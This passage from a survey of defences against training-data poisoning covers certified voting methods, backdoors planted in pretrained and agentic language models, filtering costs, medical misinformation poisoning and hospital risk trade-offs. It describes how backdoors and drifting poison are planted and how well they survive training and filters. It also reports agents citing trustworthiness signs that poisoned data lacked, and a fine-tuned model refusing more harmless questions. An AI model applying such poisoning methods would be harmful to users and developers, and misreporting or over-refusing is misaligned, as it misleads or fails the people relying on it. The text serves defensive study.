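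These certificates treat every input separately, as if the attacker could choose new poison for each. An attacker who wants to change many answers has to do it with a single set of poisoned examples. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) calculate how many predictions one set can change at once. They also replace bagging's random draws with a fixed rule that limits how many models any one example can reach. For a single poisoned example, collective certificates differ little from separate ones. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, Wang, Levine and Feizi found that the collective certificate raised certified accuracy from 67.9% to 68.8%.

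Backdoors are another gap, because a DPA certificate covers only one exact input. If an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign, the certificate for a photograph of the original sign doesn't apply to a photograph of the altered one. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) extends bagging to cover changes to the input as well. It randomly changes some of the values in each sampled training set and in the new input, then takes the vote over many of these noisy versions. The noise often destroys part of a small trigger, so it is possible to prove a limit on the trigger's effect. Zhang and colleagues report that BagFlip did better than earlier certified methods against backdoors and at least as well against attacks without a trigger.

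Noise also makes the data harder to learn from. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) generalises bagging and BagFlip and allows other kinds of noise. On the simple task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, its method kept certified accuracy above 45% against a backdoor with 2% of the training images poisoned. An older method that adds noise to the whole training set without sampling could certify practically nothing beyond 0.5%. But the guarantee assumed that the attacker changes each image only slightly. In a related test on all ten digits, doubling the permitted change removed almost all the advantage over plain bagging. Adding noise to the labels improved on plain bagging only when there were two classes, because the model learns what an image shows only from its label.

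### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

All these methods lose accuracy because each model sees little data, so their guarantees depend on how many examples a task requires. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that the same is true of every possible defence. Take one input, such as a photograph of a particular bird, and let *n* be the smallest number of clean examples from which any learner could classify it reliably. If the training set has *N* examples, the conjecture is that an attacker who adds or removes a number proportional to

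*N*/*n*

can leave any learner no better than guessing on that input.

If *N* is 50,000 and *n* is 1,000, the limit is about 50, ignoring the constant. With 50 poisoned examples, a random sample of 1,000 contains one on average, so the learner can't rely on having enough clean examples together. DPA with 50 parts tolerates up to 25 poisoned examples. So if the conjecture is true, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few examples as any model could.

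The paper proves the conjecture for two simplified tasks. In one, the inputs have nothing in common, so a learner can only memorise their labels. In the other, the inputs are already sorted perfectly into groups, and the learner only has to find out each group's label. The paper also presents a proof for classes that follow bell curves, but it falls short of the conjecture because it gives only a minimum for the number of clean examples needed, and the true number can be much higher. Halving the distance between two bell curves quadruples the number of examples needed to tell them apart but only about halves the poison needed to confuse them. When the curves are very close together, a defence can therefore tolerate more poison than *N*/*n* suggests.

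Kearns and Li's bound concerns the overall error rate, whereas the conjecture applies to each input separately. Its consequences are worst for rare cases. If five of the 50,000 photographs show a rare bird that a model can't identify from anything else it has learned, a learner needs about 10,000 random examples to see one of them. *N*/*n* is therefore about 5, and the attacker needs roughly as many poisoned photographs as there are genuine ones of the bird. This is the memorisation task, for which the conjecture is proved, and it agrees with the result of Jagielski and colleagues for small subpopulations.

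Voting can fail on such cases without any attack. If there are 20 photographs of the bird and 50 parts, only about 17 of the 50 models will be trained on any of them. The other 33 may all vote for a more common species. A developer can help by collecting more photographs of the bird or using a model that can learn from fewer.

The limit may be too pessimistic for attacks on overall performance. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the poisoned examples that change one prediction may not change another, so an attacker can't necessarily change every prediction with the same small set.

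The conjecture also suggests improving the defence by training voting models that need less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi trained theirs on more varied altered copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, the models then reached the same accuracy with half as much data, so the researchers could split the data into twice as many parts. The vote tolerated roughly twice as many poisoned images, with no loss of accuracy. On traffic signs, it tolerated more than three times as many.

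### Borrowing accuracy from a pretrained model

A classifier needs far fewer labelled examples if it builds on a network that already represents images well. Levine and Feizi used this in a second version of DPA, which protects only against false labels. They trained one network on all the CIFAR-10 images without labels, so that it represented similar images in similar ways. They then trained a simple classifier for each part of the training data, using that part's labels and the shared network's representations.

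| Parts | Accuracy of ordinary DPA | Accuracy with a shared network | Median certificate with a shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 90.9% | 25 false labels |
| 250 | 55.7% | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | 89.0% | 392 |

This recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the guarantee holds only if the images themselves are unaltered. Every classifier depends on the shared network, so an attacker who altered a few images could in principle affect all the votes at once. The guarantee therefore does not cover clean-label attacks.

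A developer can also download a pretrained model and build a classifier from it using a few labelled examples per class. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) presents a certified method for doing this. The method measures the distance between a new input's representation and that of each example, takes the trimmed mean of the distances within each class, and picks the class with the smallest mean.

Suppose a new photograph lies at distances of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 from five examples of dogs, and 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 from five examples of cats. FCert drops the highest and lowest distance in each class, which leaves averages of 1.2 and 2.2, so it labels the photograph "dog". An attacker then replaces the nearest dog with an image at a distance of 100, and the furthest cat with a copy of the photograph, at a distance of 0. The trimmed averages become 1.3 and 2.1, so the label is still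 "dog", whereas ordinary averages would have given "cat". Two poisoned examples per class would defeat this version, but a developer could discard two distances at each end.

In tests on photographs, FCert was as accurate without an attack as the best ordinary methods for learning from a few examples, and took about as long to run. This is the strongest evidence that a certificate need not reduce accuracy much. But the certificate covers only the handful of labelled examples, which a careful developer could perhaps check by hand. It also holds only if nobody has poisoned the pretrained model. That model's training data may include web images, and Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could buy control of some such images.

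### What the guarantees cost to compute

Training many models on small parts of the data takes less computing time than one might expect. Based on Levine and Feizi's timings, 50 CIFAR-10 models take about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, and 1,000 take about five hours. Finite Aggregation with 1,600 models would take about 40 hours if each model took as long as one of those 50. A developer with several processors can train models at the same time. Rose and Oprea trained 1,000 models for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for handwritten digits.

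Using the models can be a bigger problem than training them, because all of them have to run for every answer. Wang and Feizi reduced the computation by dividing the width of each network by √*k*, since a network that learns from less data can be smaller. Training 16 such networks on ImageNet took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 for the single undefended model. But classifying 50,000 images took 78 to 119 seconds instead of about 14. The extra time might not matter for a hospital that reads a few hundred scans a day, but it could for a car that has to recognise a sign immediately.

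### Certificates that look inside the models

The standard certificate assumes that a single poisoned example can change a model's vote. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2. Three changed votes would produce a tie, so the certificate is at most three. If each of those three models would change its vote only after 30 false labels, the attacker would need about 90.

An exact method of calculating such numbers for neural networks appeared in 2025, but it could handle only a few hundred training examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) describes a method fast enough for standard image datasets. On CIFAR-10, ten parts gave a median certificate of 219 false labels, while 1,000 parts gave 173. On handwritten digits, 12 parts gave 356 and 1,200 gave 82. In several tests, a single model trained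 on all the data had a higher certified accuracy than a vote among models of the same kind.

So far this applies only to false labels. The main results also concern idealised networks of infinite width, trained with settings that limit each label's influence, and are approximations for ordinary networks. If the results extended to other attacks, developers could divide their data less finely and avoid much of the loss of accuracy.

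Dividing the data is especially harmful when the connections between examples carry information, as in a network of citations between papers. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that when the connections were split into more than about 30 parts, the vote became less accurate than a model that ignored the connections. Predicting the missing connections and letting the models supply labels for one another generally restored clean accuracy to 70–80%.

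Voting also works for models that write text, which can vote on each word or part of a word. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a test on OLMo-1B, a small language model. The attacker tried to make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Starbucks, by manipulating 10% of the preference data, the comparisons between answers that developers use to adjust a model's behaviour. At a setting that produces fairly predictable text, the attack succeeded between 9% and 36% of the time against a single model, depending on the subject, and at most 1.6% of the time against a vote of 20 models. These rates were measured for one attack, and a certificate for 20 votes could cover only far smaller amounts of poison than 10% of the data.

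## Language models trained on web text

Few developers could afford to pretrain 50 large language models and combine their outputs by voting, so they depend on cheaper defences. Developers also train these models on far more data than anyone can check. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token in hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, most of them from the open web. The developer then fine-tunes it on a much smaller collection of example answers, and often on preference data as well. An attacker could poison the data used in any of these stages, but may only need to publish text online to reach the pretraining data.

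### 250 documents at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that at least some backdoors need about as many poison samples in a large model as in a small one. Larger models had seemed harder to poison because researchers measured attacks on pretraining by the poison fraction, which was often around 0.1%, or 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

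They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained separate models on half and twice that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data and trained every combination three times.

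The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured this by perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant that the output had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

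Fine-tuning gave similar results. When the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, a backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the set contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. In the largest set, that is less than 0.1% of the data.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the poison fraction rose. This general damage grew roughly as a power of the fraction, so extra clean data dilutes this kind of attack even though it doesn't dilute a backdoor. They explain this with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry useful information, and the best compromise between keeping those examples and limiting the poison produces a power law.

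### How far the result extends

An attacker might want a model to do something more harmful than produce gibberish, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned documents. Their largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

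A second backdoor made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. It worked almost every time just after the poisoning, but faded slowly and only partly over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean data. How fast it faded depended on how the team had spread the poisoned data across the batches.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harmful behaviour in models taken through a complete training process. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, including text that linked a trigger to a malicious command. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. They counted the attack as successful on a request if any of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's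 request might contain, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of test requests for the largest agent, and on 51.9% and 13.1% for smaller agents. When the trigger was a rare string, it succeeded on 10.5% for the largest agent.

These rates required a poison fraction of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the command appeared for only 1.4% of requests. There is therefore good evidence that a harmful backdoor can survive ordinary training, but not that 250 documents can plant a reliable one.

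Capability tests revealed neither kind of backdoor. The 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after poisoned pretraining and 58.3% after clean pretraining. The language-switching backdoor changed each of eight benchmark scores by at most one point.

### The arithmetic of a web-scale filter

In the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, the 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens. A filter with a false positive rate of 1% would remove about 2.6 billion clean tokens from this dataset, or about 6,000 for each poisoned one, even if it caught all the poison. In the earlier example with 50,000 images, the filter had a higher false positive rate of 5% but removed only about five clean images for each poisoned one. To remove no more clean tokens than poisoned ones, the web-scale filter could wrongly remove only about one clean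 token in 600,000.

If the attacker publishes 250 documents, the filter only has to catch 150, because 100 were too few to work. But an attacker who expects a filter can publish more. To leave the same 100, the filter would have to catch 98% of 5,000 documents, or 99.8% of 50,000. Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that filters need to catch nearly all the poison.

Losing 1% of the data probably matters little on average. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning about biological weapons by deleting documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, but a model with 6.9 billion parameters showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The team repeated a little of the remaining text to keep the total amount of training the same. A more selective version passed the flagged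 documents to a small classifier for a second check, which used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The experiment shows that a model can lose a good deal of text without becoming worse in general, but not that a poison filter would work, because these filters looked for a subject rather than for poison.

### Rare languages and specialist subjects

As with minority groups in image data, a small language can lose a much larger share of its text than the average. A language that supplies 0.01% of the 260 billion tokens has 26 million. If the filter wrongly removed 1% of the text in every language, this one would lose 260,000 tokens, which is tolerable. But a filter that looks for improbable text may mistake an unfamiliar language for gibberish. If it deleted half of the language's text, 13 million tokens would be lost, yet the overall false positive rate would rise only from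 1% to about 1.005%.

Attackers may also find it easier to target languages with little web text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that poison can more easily saturate that text, but does not measure this. The arithmetic supports the argument, since 420,000 poisoned tokens would be 1.6% of the imagined language's text, about 10,000 times their share of the whole dataset. A developer therefore has more reason to filter such a language strictly, but less text to spare if the filter removes clean text by mistake.

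Specialist text has the same problem, since case reports and chemical notation can also look unusual to a general filter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) deliberately removed medical text from pretraining data to see whether a model could be prevented from learning one subject. Models with 1.8 billion parameters then scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores fell slightly in biology and not at all in other subjects. With the strictest method, the model predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. An accidental loss would presumably be much smaller, but tests of general knowledge could miss it too.

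The experiment also suggests that a filter loses less useful knowledge if it deletes individual tokens instead of whole documents, because the model can still learn from the rest of a page that contains one medical sentence. Rathi and Radford found that when both methods reduced medical ability equally, removing tokens did less harm to the model's knowledge of biology. The same approach could remove a poisoned passage from an otherwise useful article, if the filter can recognise the passage.

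### What ordinary data cleaning removes

Developers already clean web text for reasons unrelated to poisoning. They discard pages that break simple rules about length, symbols and repetition, pages in unwanted languages, and pages that a quality classifier scores poorly. Graf and colleagues tested whether this cleaning also removes poison. They simulated poisoned comments on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran the pages through filters used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset.

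The filters removed 94.5% of the pages on which a poisoned comment had survived text extraction, but they also removed 92.8% of comparable pages with ordinary comments. They selected pages by quality and barely distinguished poisoned comments from ordinary ones. The team estimates that a poisoned comment would survive the whole process on about 0.13% of all pages in the archive, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3.

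Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference. The tool compared whole pages, so it did not treat different articles with identical comments as duplicates. Deduplication should work better against an attacker who republishes one complete document many times.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims that Graf and colleagues had planted. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text, so it will usually keep a false claim that is well written.

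Developers who select their sources don't need to recognise poison, but they can lose a lot of text. Excluding Common Crawl from Dolma 3, for example, would remove 97% of the available documents. Graf and colleagues suggest milder measures, such as removing user comments before training or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. They detected comment systems on only 3.4% of pages, so removing comments would probably discard little text overall, though it might discard more in languages or subjects where much of the writing takes place on forums. Removing comments would not protect against poison on websites that the attacker owns, and the team did not measure how it affects a trained model.

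### Training a backdoor away

A developer can train a model further on clean data without first finding the poison, but the results vary widely. Souly and colleagues briefly fine-tuned their language-switching model on German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. These examples trained the model against the exact behaviour the backdoor produced, which a real developer would seldom know.

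Ordinary safety training sometimes deactivates a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one planted by poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. It worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning, but clean preference training deactivated it in models of three sizes. Backdoors from pretraining can be more persistent. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an earlier study that poisoned 0.1% of the data. Three of the four planted behaviours measurably survived later training, and the exception was compliance with harmful requests.

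Hu and colleagues' agents kept their backdoor almost intact. With the ordinary trigger, the largest agent produced the malicious command for 92.0% of requests after fine-tuning and 92.7% after two further stages of clean training. Hu and colleagues suggest that the later training taught the agent how to use its tools but did not correct the false association it had learned from the web. This would also help explain the other results, because safety training directly counters a habit of obeying harmful requests.

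The effect of model size is also unsettled. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its competitor. The poison made a model with 1.3 billion parameters favour the chosen company 19 percentage points more often after pretraining, but only 2.6 points more often after clean fine-tuning. Their larger models lost a larger share of the preference than the smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor.

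Clean training can also reduce useful abilities. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), preference training on 10,000 mathematical examples weakened an attack on a model's reasoning, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time and the model's benchmark scores fell. The new examples probably conflicted with good reasoning patterns as well as planted ones. Narrow fine-tuning can reduce abilities even when none of the data is poisoned. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 clean examples, its score on easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%, and its refusal rate on harmless but alarming-sounding questions rose from 6% to 29%. Part of the lower score came from answers in the wrong format, and the team was not trying to remove a backdoor. Still, a developer who uses fine-tuning as a defence needs examples of everything the model is supposed to keep doing.

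Many customers can't apply these repairs themselves. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), defences applied after training rely on full access to the model and a small clean dataset. A hospital that uses a model over the internet usually doesn't have that access.

### Poisoned medical text

In medicine, poisoned training data can be dangerous even without a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues inserted AI-written medical misinformation into the Pile, a popular training dataset, and published the results in *Nature Medicine*. AHRQ PSNet, a US health agency's patient-safety site, summarises the study in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

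In one test, researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning. Some of those errors would have occurred anyway, because models trained on clean data also make mistakes. The attacks also increased harmful answers on medical subjects that the misinformation did not cover.

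The poisoned models performed as well on standard benchmarks as before, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* and NYU Langone, the medical centre where the research took place. A model can evidently answer benchmark questions correctly while giving more harmful advice in its own words, so a hospital that chose a model by its benchmark score would have had no warning of the damage.

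Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles. This assumes that the poison fraction must stay the same as the dataset grows. The near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found suggests that fewer articles might be enough. But they studied backdoors, and their result may not apply to false beliefs, which are contradicted by correct statements in the training data.

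Alber and colleagues proposed catching harmful answers by checking the model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The review gives its precision, the share of flagged content that was harmful, as 81.3%, but the review's combined score for precision and detection rate, 85.7%, implies a precision of about 80.3%. With either figure, nearly a fifth of the warnings were false.

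That share would probably be higher in everyday use, where harmful answers are rarer than in a test. If half of the test passages were harmful, a precision of 80.3% would mean that the check wrongly flagged about 23% of the sound ones. At that rate, if a hospital's model gave 1,000 answers and 50 were harmful, the check would catch 46 of the harmful answers and wrongly flag about 214 sound ones. Many of these might concern rare diseases or recent treatments, since a correct statement can be missing from the graph.

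Checking outputs leaves the training data alone, so the model loses no knowledge. However, the system may block correct answers, or staff may have to review them. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking actions instead of text. A backdoored agent has to issue the malicious command whatever the trigger was, so the owner can run the agent in an isolated environment, restrict its permissions or require a person to approve risky commands. Hu and colleagues did not measure how many attacks these safeguards would stop or how much legitimate work they would delay.

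## Designing a high-risk system around these costs

The developer of a high-risk system has to choose among these defences, usually without knowing whether anyone will attack. One hypothetical example is a tool that reads chest scans for signs of lung cancer. Ten hospitals together use it on 100,000 scans a year, about 1% of which show cancer. Each hospital also sends 10,000 labelled scans a year to the developer, which retrains the model every year on everything collected so far.

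### Who can alter the scans, and which errors matter

The people best placed to poison this tool work at the hospitals. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators among the staff who can add or change training data as part of their ordinary work. None of them needs access to the model itself. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, an insider slips 250 to 300 altered images into a hospital's image archive, and the retrained model then misses pneumonia in particular groups of patients.

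Abtahi and colleagues argue that 100 to 500 poisoned examples are enough for an attack to succeed, however large the dataset. That is plausible for a backdoor with a bold trigger, since poisoning 32 of 1.28 million images gave a 70% success rate in the ImageNet tests of voting defences. An attack without a trigger on a whole group of patients probably needs more, because the amount of poison required grows with the size of the group.

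If one hospital supplies 250 false scans, they make up 0.25% of the year's data but 2.5% of that hospital's contribution. The developer is therefore more likely to notice them by checking each hospital separately. But a hospital with unusual patients will also look suspicious, as hospital G did in the federated learning example.

The tool can also corrupt its own training data. *Medical machine learning operations* warns that models trained on other models' labels can deteriorate. If a radiologist accepts the tool's answer without checking it and the hospital returns it as a label, the next model will learn the tool's mistakes, whether or not an attacker caused them. The developer needs some labels from radiologists who have not seen the tool's answer.

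The harm from an error depends on how the hospitals use the tool. A false alarm usually leads to a second look, while a missed cancer may go untreated. If radiologists read every scan and the tool acts as a second reader, a cancer that a poisoned tool misses goes undetected only if the radiologist misses it too. But then the tool saves no reading time. If radiologists never see the scans that the tool marks as clear, nobody catches the cancers it misses.

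### A break-even sum

Suppose a filter adds 0.5 percentage points of error, or 500 errors a year on 100,000 scans. Suppose also that the chance of an attack is 2% a year and that the filter lowers the attack's chance of success by 90 points, from 95% to 5%. These figures are an illustration, not estimates. The filter would prevent a successful attack with probability 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 a year, or about once in 56 years. It is worth having only if

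0.018 × *H* > 500,

where *H* is the harm done by a successful attack, measured in ordinary errors. *H* must therefore be more than about 28,000. The table shows how this threshold changes with the two least certain figures.

| Yearly chance of attack | Defence adds 0.1 points of error | 0.5 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 56,000 | 278,000 | 1,111,000 |
| 2% | 5,600 | 28,000 | 111,000 |
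| 20% | 560 | 2,800 | 11,000 |

A single attack could do as much harm as about 28,000 ordinary errors. If it caused 100 missed cancers before anyone noticed, each missed cancer would have to be as bad as 278 ordinary errors to do that much harm. This is conceivable if most ordinary errors are false alarms.

However, the filter's own errors may include missed cancers. With these figures, it prevents an average of 0.018 × 100 = 1.8 missed cancers a year. If two or more of its 500 additional errors are missed cancers, it causes more than it prevents. In that case, giving missed cancers a greater weight makes the filter look worse.

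### Why the sum can mislead

Too few attacks have been documented to estimate their probability, and an attack that looks like ordinary bias may never be recorded. The developer can instead calculate how likely an attack would have to be for the filter to be worth having. If a successful attack would be as bad as 5,000 ordinary errors, that threshold is a yearly chance of about 11%, and the developer has to judge only whether the true chance is likely to be above or below it. A hospital may also reasonably use the filter when the chance is below the threshold, to avoid a rare disaster, just as people buy insurance that costs more than their average loss.

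Attackers also respond to defences, so the 2% and the 90 points can both change. If an adaptive attack cuts the filter's benefit from 90 points to 30, the threshold rises from 28,000 to about 83,000. If the filter instead deters half of the attempts, the threshold falls only from 28,000 to about 27,000, because the filter was already stopping most attacks.

The sum also leaves out who suffers the errors. Suppose a group makes up 5% of patients and half of the 500 additional errors fall on it. Its error rate rises by five percentage points, while everyone else's rises by about 0.26. The EPIC filter had a similar effect on blond men in CelebA. Abtahi and colleagues warn that doctors might mistake a poisoning attack on one group for a familiar health disparity. A filter that removes too much legitimate data could produce the same pattern, so a developer who finds a group with many missed cancers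 can't tell from this alone whether poison or the defence caused them.

### Measures that cost time or coverage

The developer can reduce the chance of an attack, or the harm it does, without changing how the model learns. The costs in the table assume that a radiologist takes five minutes to read a scan.

| Measure | Main cost for the scan reader | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Administration and slower corrections | Insiders who need access for their work |
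| Signed records of origin | Software at every hospital and the loss of unsigned scans | False labels from authorised staff |
| Six-month hold on new data | Older training data | Poison that nobody finds during the hold |
| Human review of flagged scans | About 435 hours a year | Clean-label poison |
| Rollback | Storage and testing of old versions | Poison already present in those versions |
| Independent safety check | A second model or reader | Mistakes that both make |
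| Abstention on 3% of scans | About 250 hours a year | Scans on which the tool is wrongly confident |

Vassilev and colleagues consider attacks on chosen targets notoriously hard to defend against, and recommend access controls and records of data origin. For access control, the hospitals could require two people to approve any bulk change to labels. For records of origin, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025) suggests cryptographic hashes and, where possible, digital certificates. If a scanner signs each image at creation, the developer can detect any later change.

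A signature doesn't prove that the label is right or that the patient is genuine. Abtahi and colleagues imagine an attacker who pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics and describe scripted symptoms, at a total cost of $20,000 to $200,000. The clinics would record these visits accurately and sign the records. The group has low confidence in this scenario, but it shows how false data could carry a valid signature. Requiring signatures can also reduce accuracy indirectly. If the smallest hospitals have old scanners that can't sign images, a rule against unsigned scans excludes their patients from the training data.

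Delaying new data relies on arrival dates, which are hard for an attacker to falsify. Wang and Feizi, in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, measure attacks by how early they began and how long they lasted, instead of by the number of poisoned examples. In a test on about 192,000 news headlines from 71 months, they trained a separate model on each month's headlines and let the latest 24 models vote on the category of a new one. An attack that began eight months ago can affect only eight of those models, no matter how many headlines it includes. The answer is safe if the other 16 models favour it over every other category by more than eight votes.

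For a sizeable share of the headlines, this guarantee covered attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, with little loss of overall accuracy. The developer has to do hardly any extra training, since the old models already exist, but has to run all of them for each answer. The method is less suited to yearly updates. In a vote of five yearly models, an attack confined to the past year could change only one vote, but the oldest model would have learned from data four to five years old.

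Older data can greatly reduce accuracy in some categories even when average accuracy hardly changes. When models were trained on the latest 12 months of headlines instead of the latest month alone, their overall accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 53.2%, but their accuracy on world news fell from 59% to 26%. Their accuracy on travel rose from 52% to 62%. Similarly, a model that reads medical scans might benefit from more years of data on a rare disease but do badly on a new disease or scanner.

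With a simple six-month hold, the newest training data would be six months old when a version came out and 18 months old when the next one replaced it. Without the hold, these figures would be zero and 12 months. The hold helps only if someone uses the time to look for poison, because data waiting in storage cause no mistakes that anyone could notice. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would take 6 to 12 months to discover the attack in their radiology scenario, but this expert judgement assumes that a poisoned model is already in use and making mistakes.

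Radiologists can reduce the accuracy lost to a filter by restoring genuine scans that it has flagged. At the rates in the earlier worked example, the filter would flag 95% of 250 poisoned scans and 5% of the clean ones, so radiologists would have to check about 5,200 scans. They could correct false labels, but clean-label poison looks genuine. If they missed it as often as the professional annotators described by Han and colleagues, they would restore about 204 of the 238 poisoned scans that the filter had caught. It would be safer to restore a scan only if its label is right and it matches its signed original, though this would still let through some poison from insiders.

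Replacing these reviewers with AI agents would save money but does not yet look safe. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), agents flagged poisoning in only 6% of 450 runs involving poisoned datasets, and the best agent flagged it in 11% of its runs. Some agents also cited signs of trustworthiness that the poisoned data did not have.

Rollback limits how long a successful attack can do harm. The developer keeps earlier versions available and decides in advance what would trigger a return to one of them. Rolling back loses the latest improvements. If the hospitals need a year to notice an attack, two successive versions may already be poisoned, so the developer should keep at least three. Vassilev and colleagues also describe poison forensics, which traces a discovered attack back to the training examples that caused it, so that the developer could remove those examples without discarding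 a whole year of data. According to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a coalition of more than 400 healthcare organisations issued guidance in November 2025 that named model poisoning as a threat requiring dedicated incident response.

Earlier versions of a model can also help reveal an attack. Abtahi and colleagues propose running the current model alongside its two previous versions and asking radiologists to examine the cases on which they disagree. Some disagreement is normal, as it is among expert radiologists, who differ on about 3% to 5% of cases. The warning sign would be a sudden rise in disagreement within one group of patients. Nobody has tested this method in hospitals, and its designers don't know how many false alarms it would cause.

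The tool can use the same comparison to abstain when the versions disagree. If they disagree on 3% of scans, the tool passes 3,000 a year to radiologists and answers the rest. Abstaining only when the current model's confidence is low would work less well against a backdoor, because a backdoored model can give a wrong answer with very high confidence.

Some safety checks don't need a second model. Abtahi and colleagues favour systems whose outputs must obey known medical constraints, and give the example of an orthodontic program that turns a video of a smile into 13 facial landmarks and eight measurements. An anatomically impossible result would reveal a fault. A program that reads scans could similarly reject a lung tumour located outside the lung. But this check can't detect a missed cancer, because a scan with no tumour is always anatomically possible. A model from another company, trained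 on different data, would have a better chance of catching the cancer.

These measures also affect whether the filter is worth its accuracy loss. Suppose access control halves the chance of an attack, and faster detection with rollback halves the harm of a successful one. The filter would then be worthwhile only if an attack without these measures would do as much harm as about 111,000 ordinary errors, four times the original threshold. The developer should therefore first consider the measures that reduce accuracy only slightly, and then calculate whether a filter is still justified.

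### Freezing the model or retraining it

The developer could stop new poison from entering the model by never retraining it, but a frozen model gradually goes out of date, as the industrial sabotage detectors in the NIST taxonomy do. The study behind that example, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020), cites earlier work on one test plant where the normal signals changed so much over time that a detector trained on old data became useless until it was retrained.

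Their own detector learned to compress and reconstruct short sequences of sensor readings, and raised an alarm when its reconstruction differed too much from the real readings. Operators retrained it on new readings that had not triggered an alarm. An attacker who controlled one sensor could report slightly false values, wait for the detector to learn them, and then report values further from the truth. Eventually the detector would accept a report that a full water tank was nearly empty, and the plant would overfill it.

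The team simulated seven such attacks using data from a small water treatment plant in Singapore. All seven succeeded when the detector examined two readings at a time, and they needed between one and 11 poisoned sequences. When it examined 30 at a time, six succeeded and needed between five and 39. The longer sequences lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, from about 0.85 to 0.83.

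Other defences had even smaller drawbacks. Lowering the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 made many attacks fail. The original setting was too lax, since on these data the threshold could fall to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Running two detectors together also helped in a test on artificial signals. One attack needed 62 poisoned sequences to deceive both detectors, compared with eight to deceive one alone and five to deceive the other.

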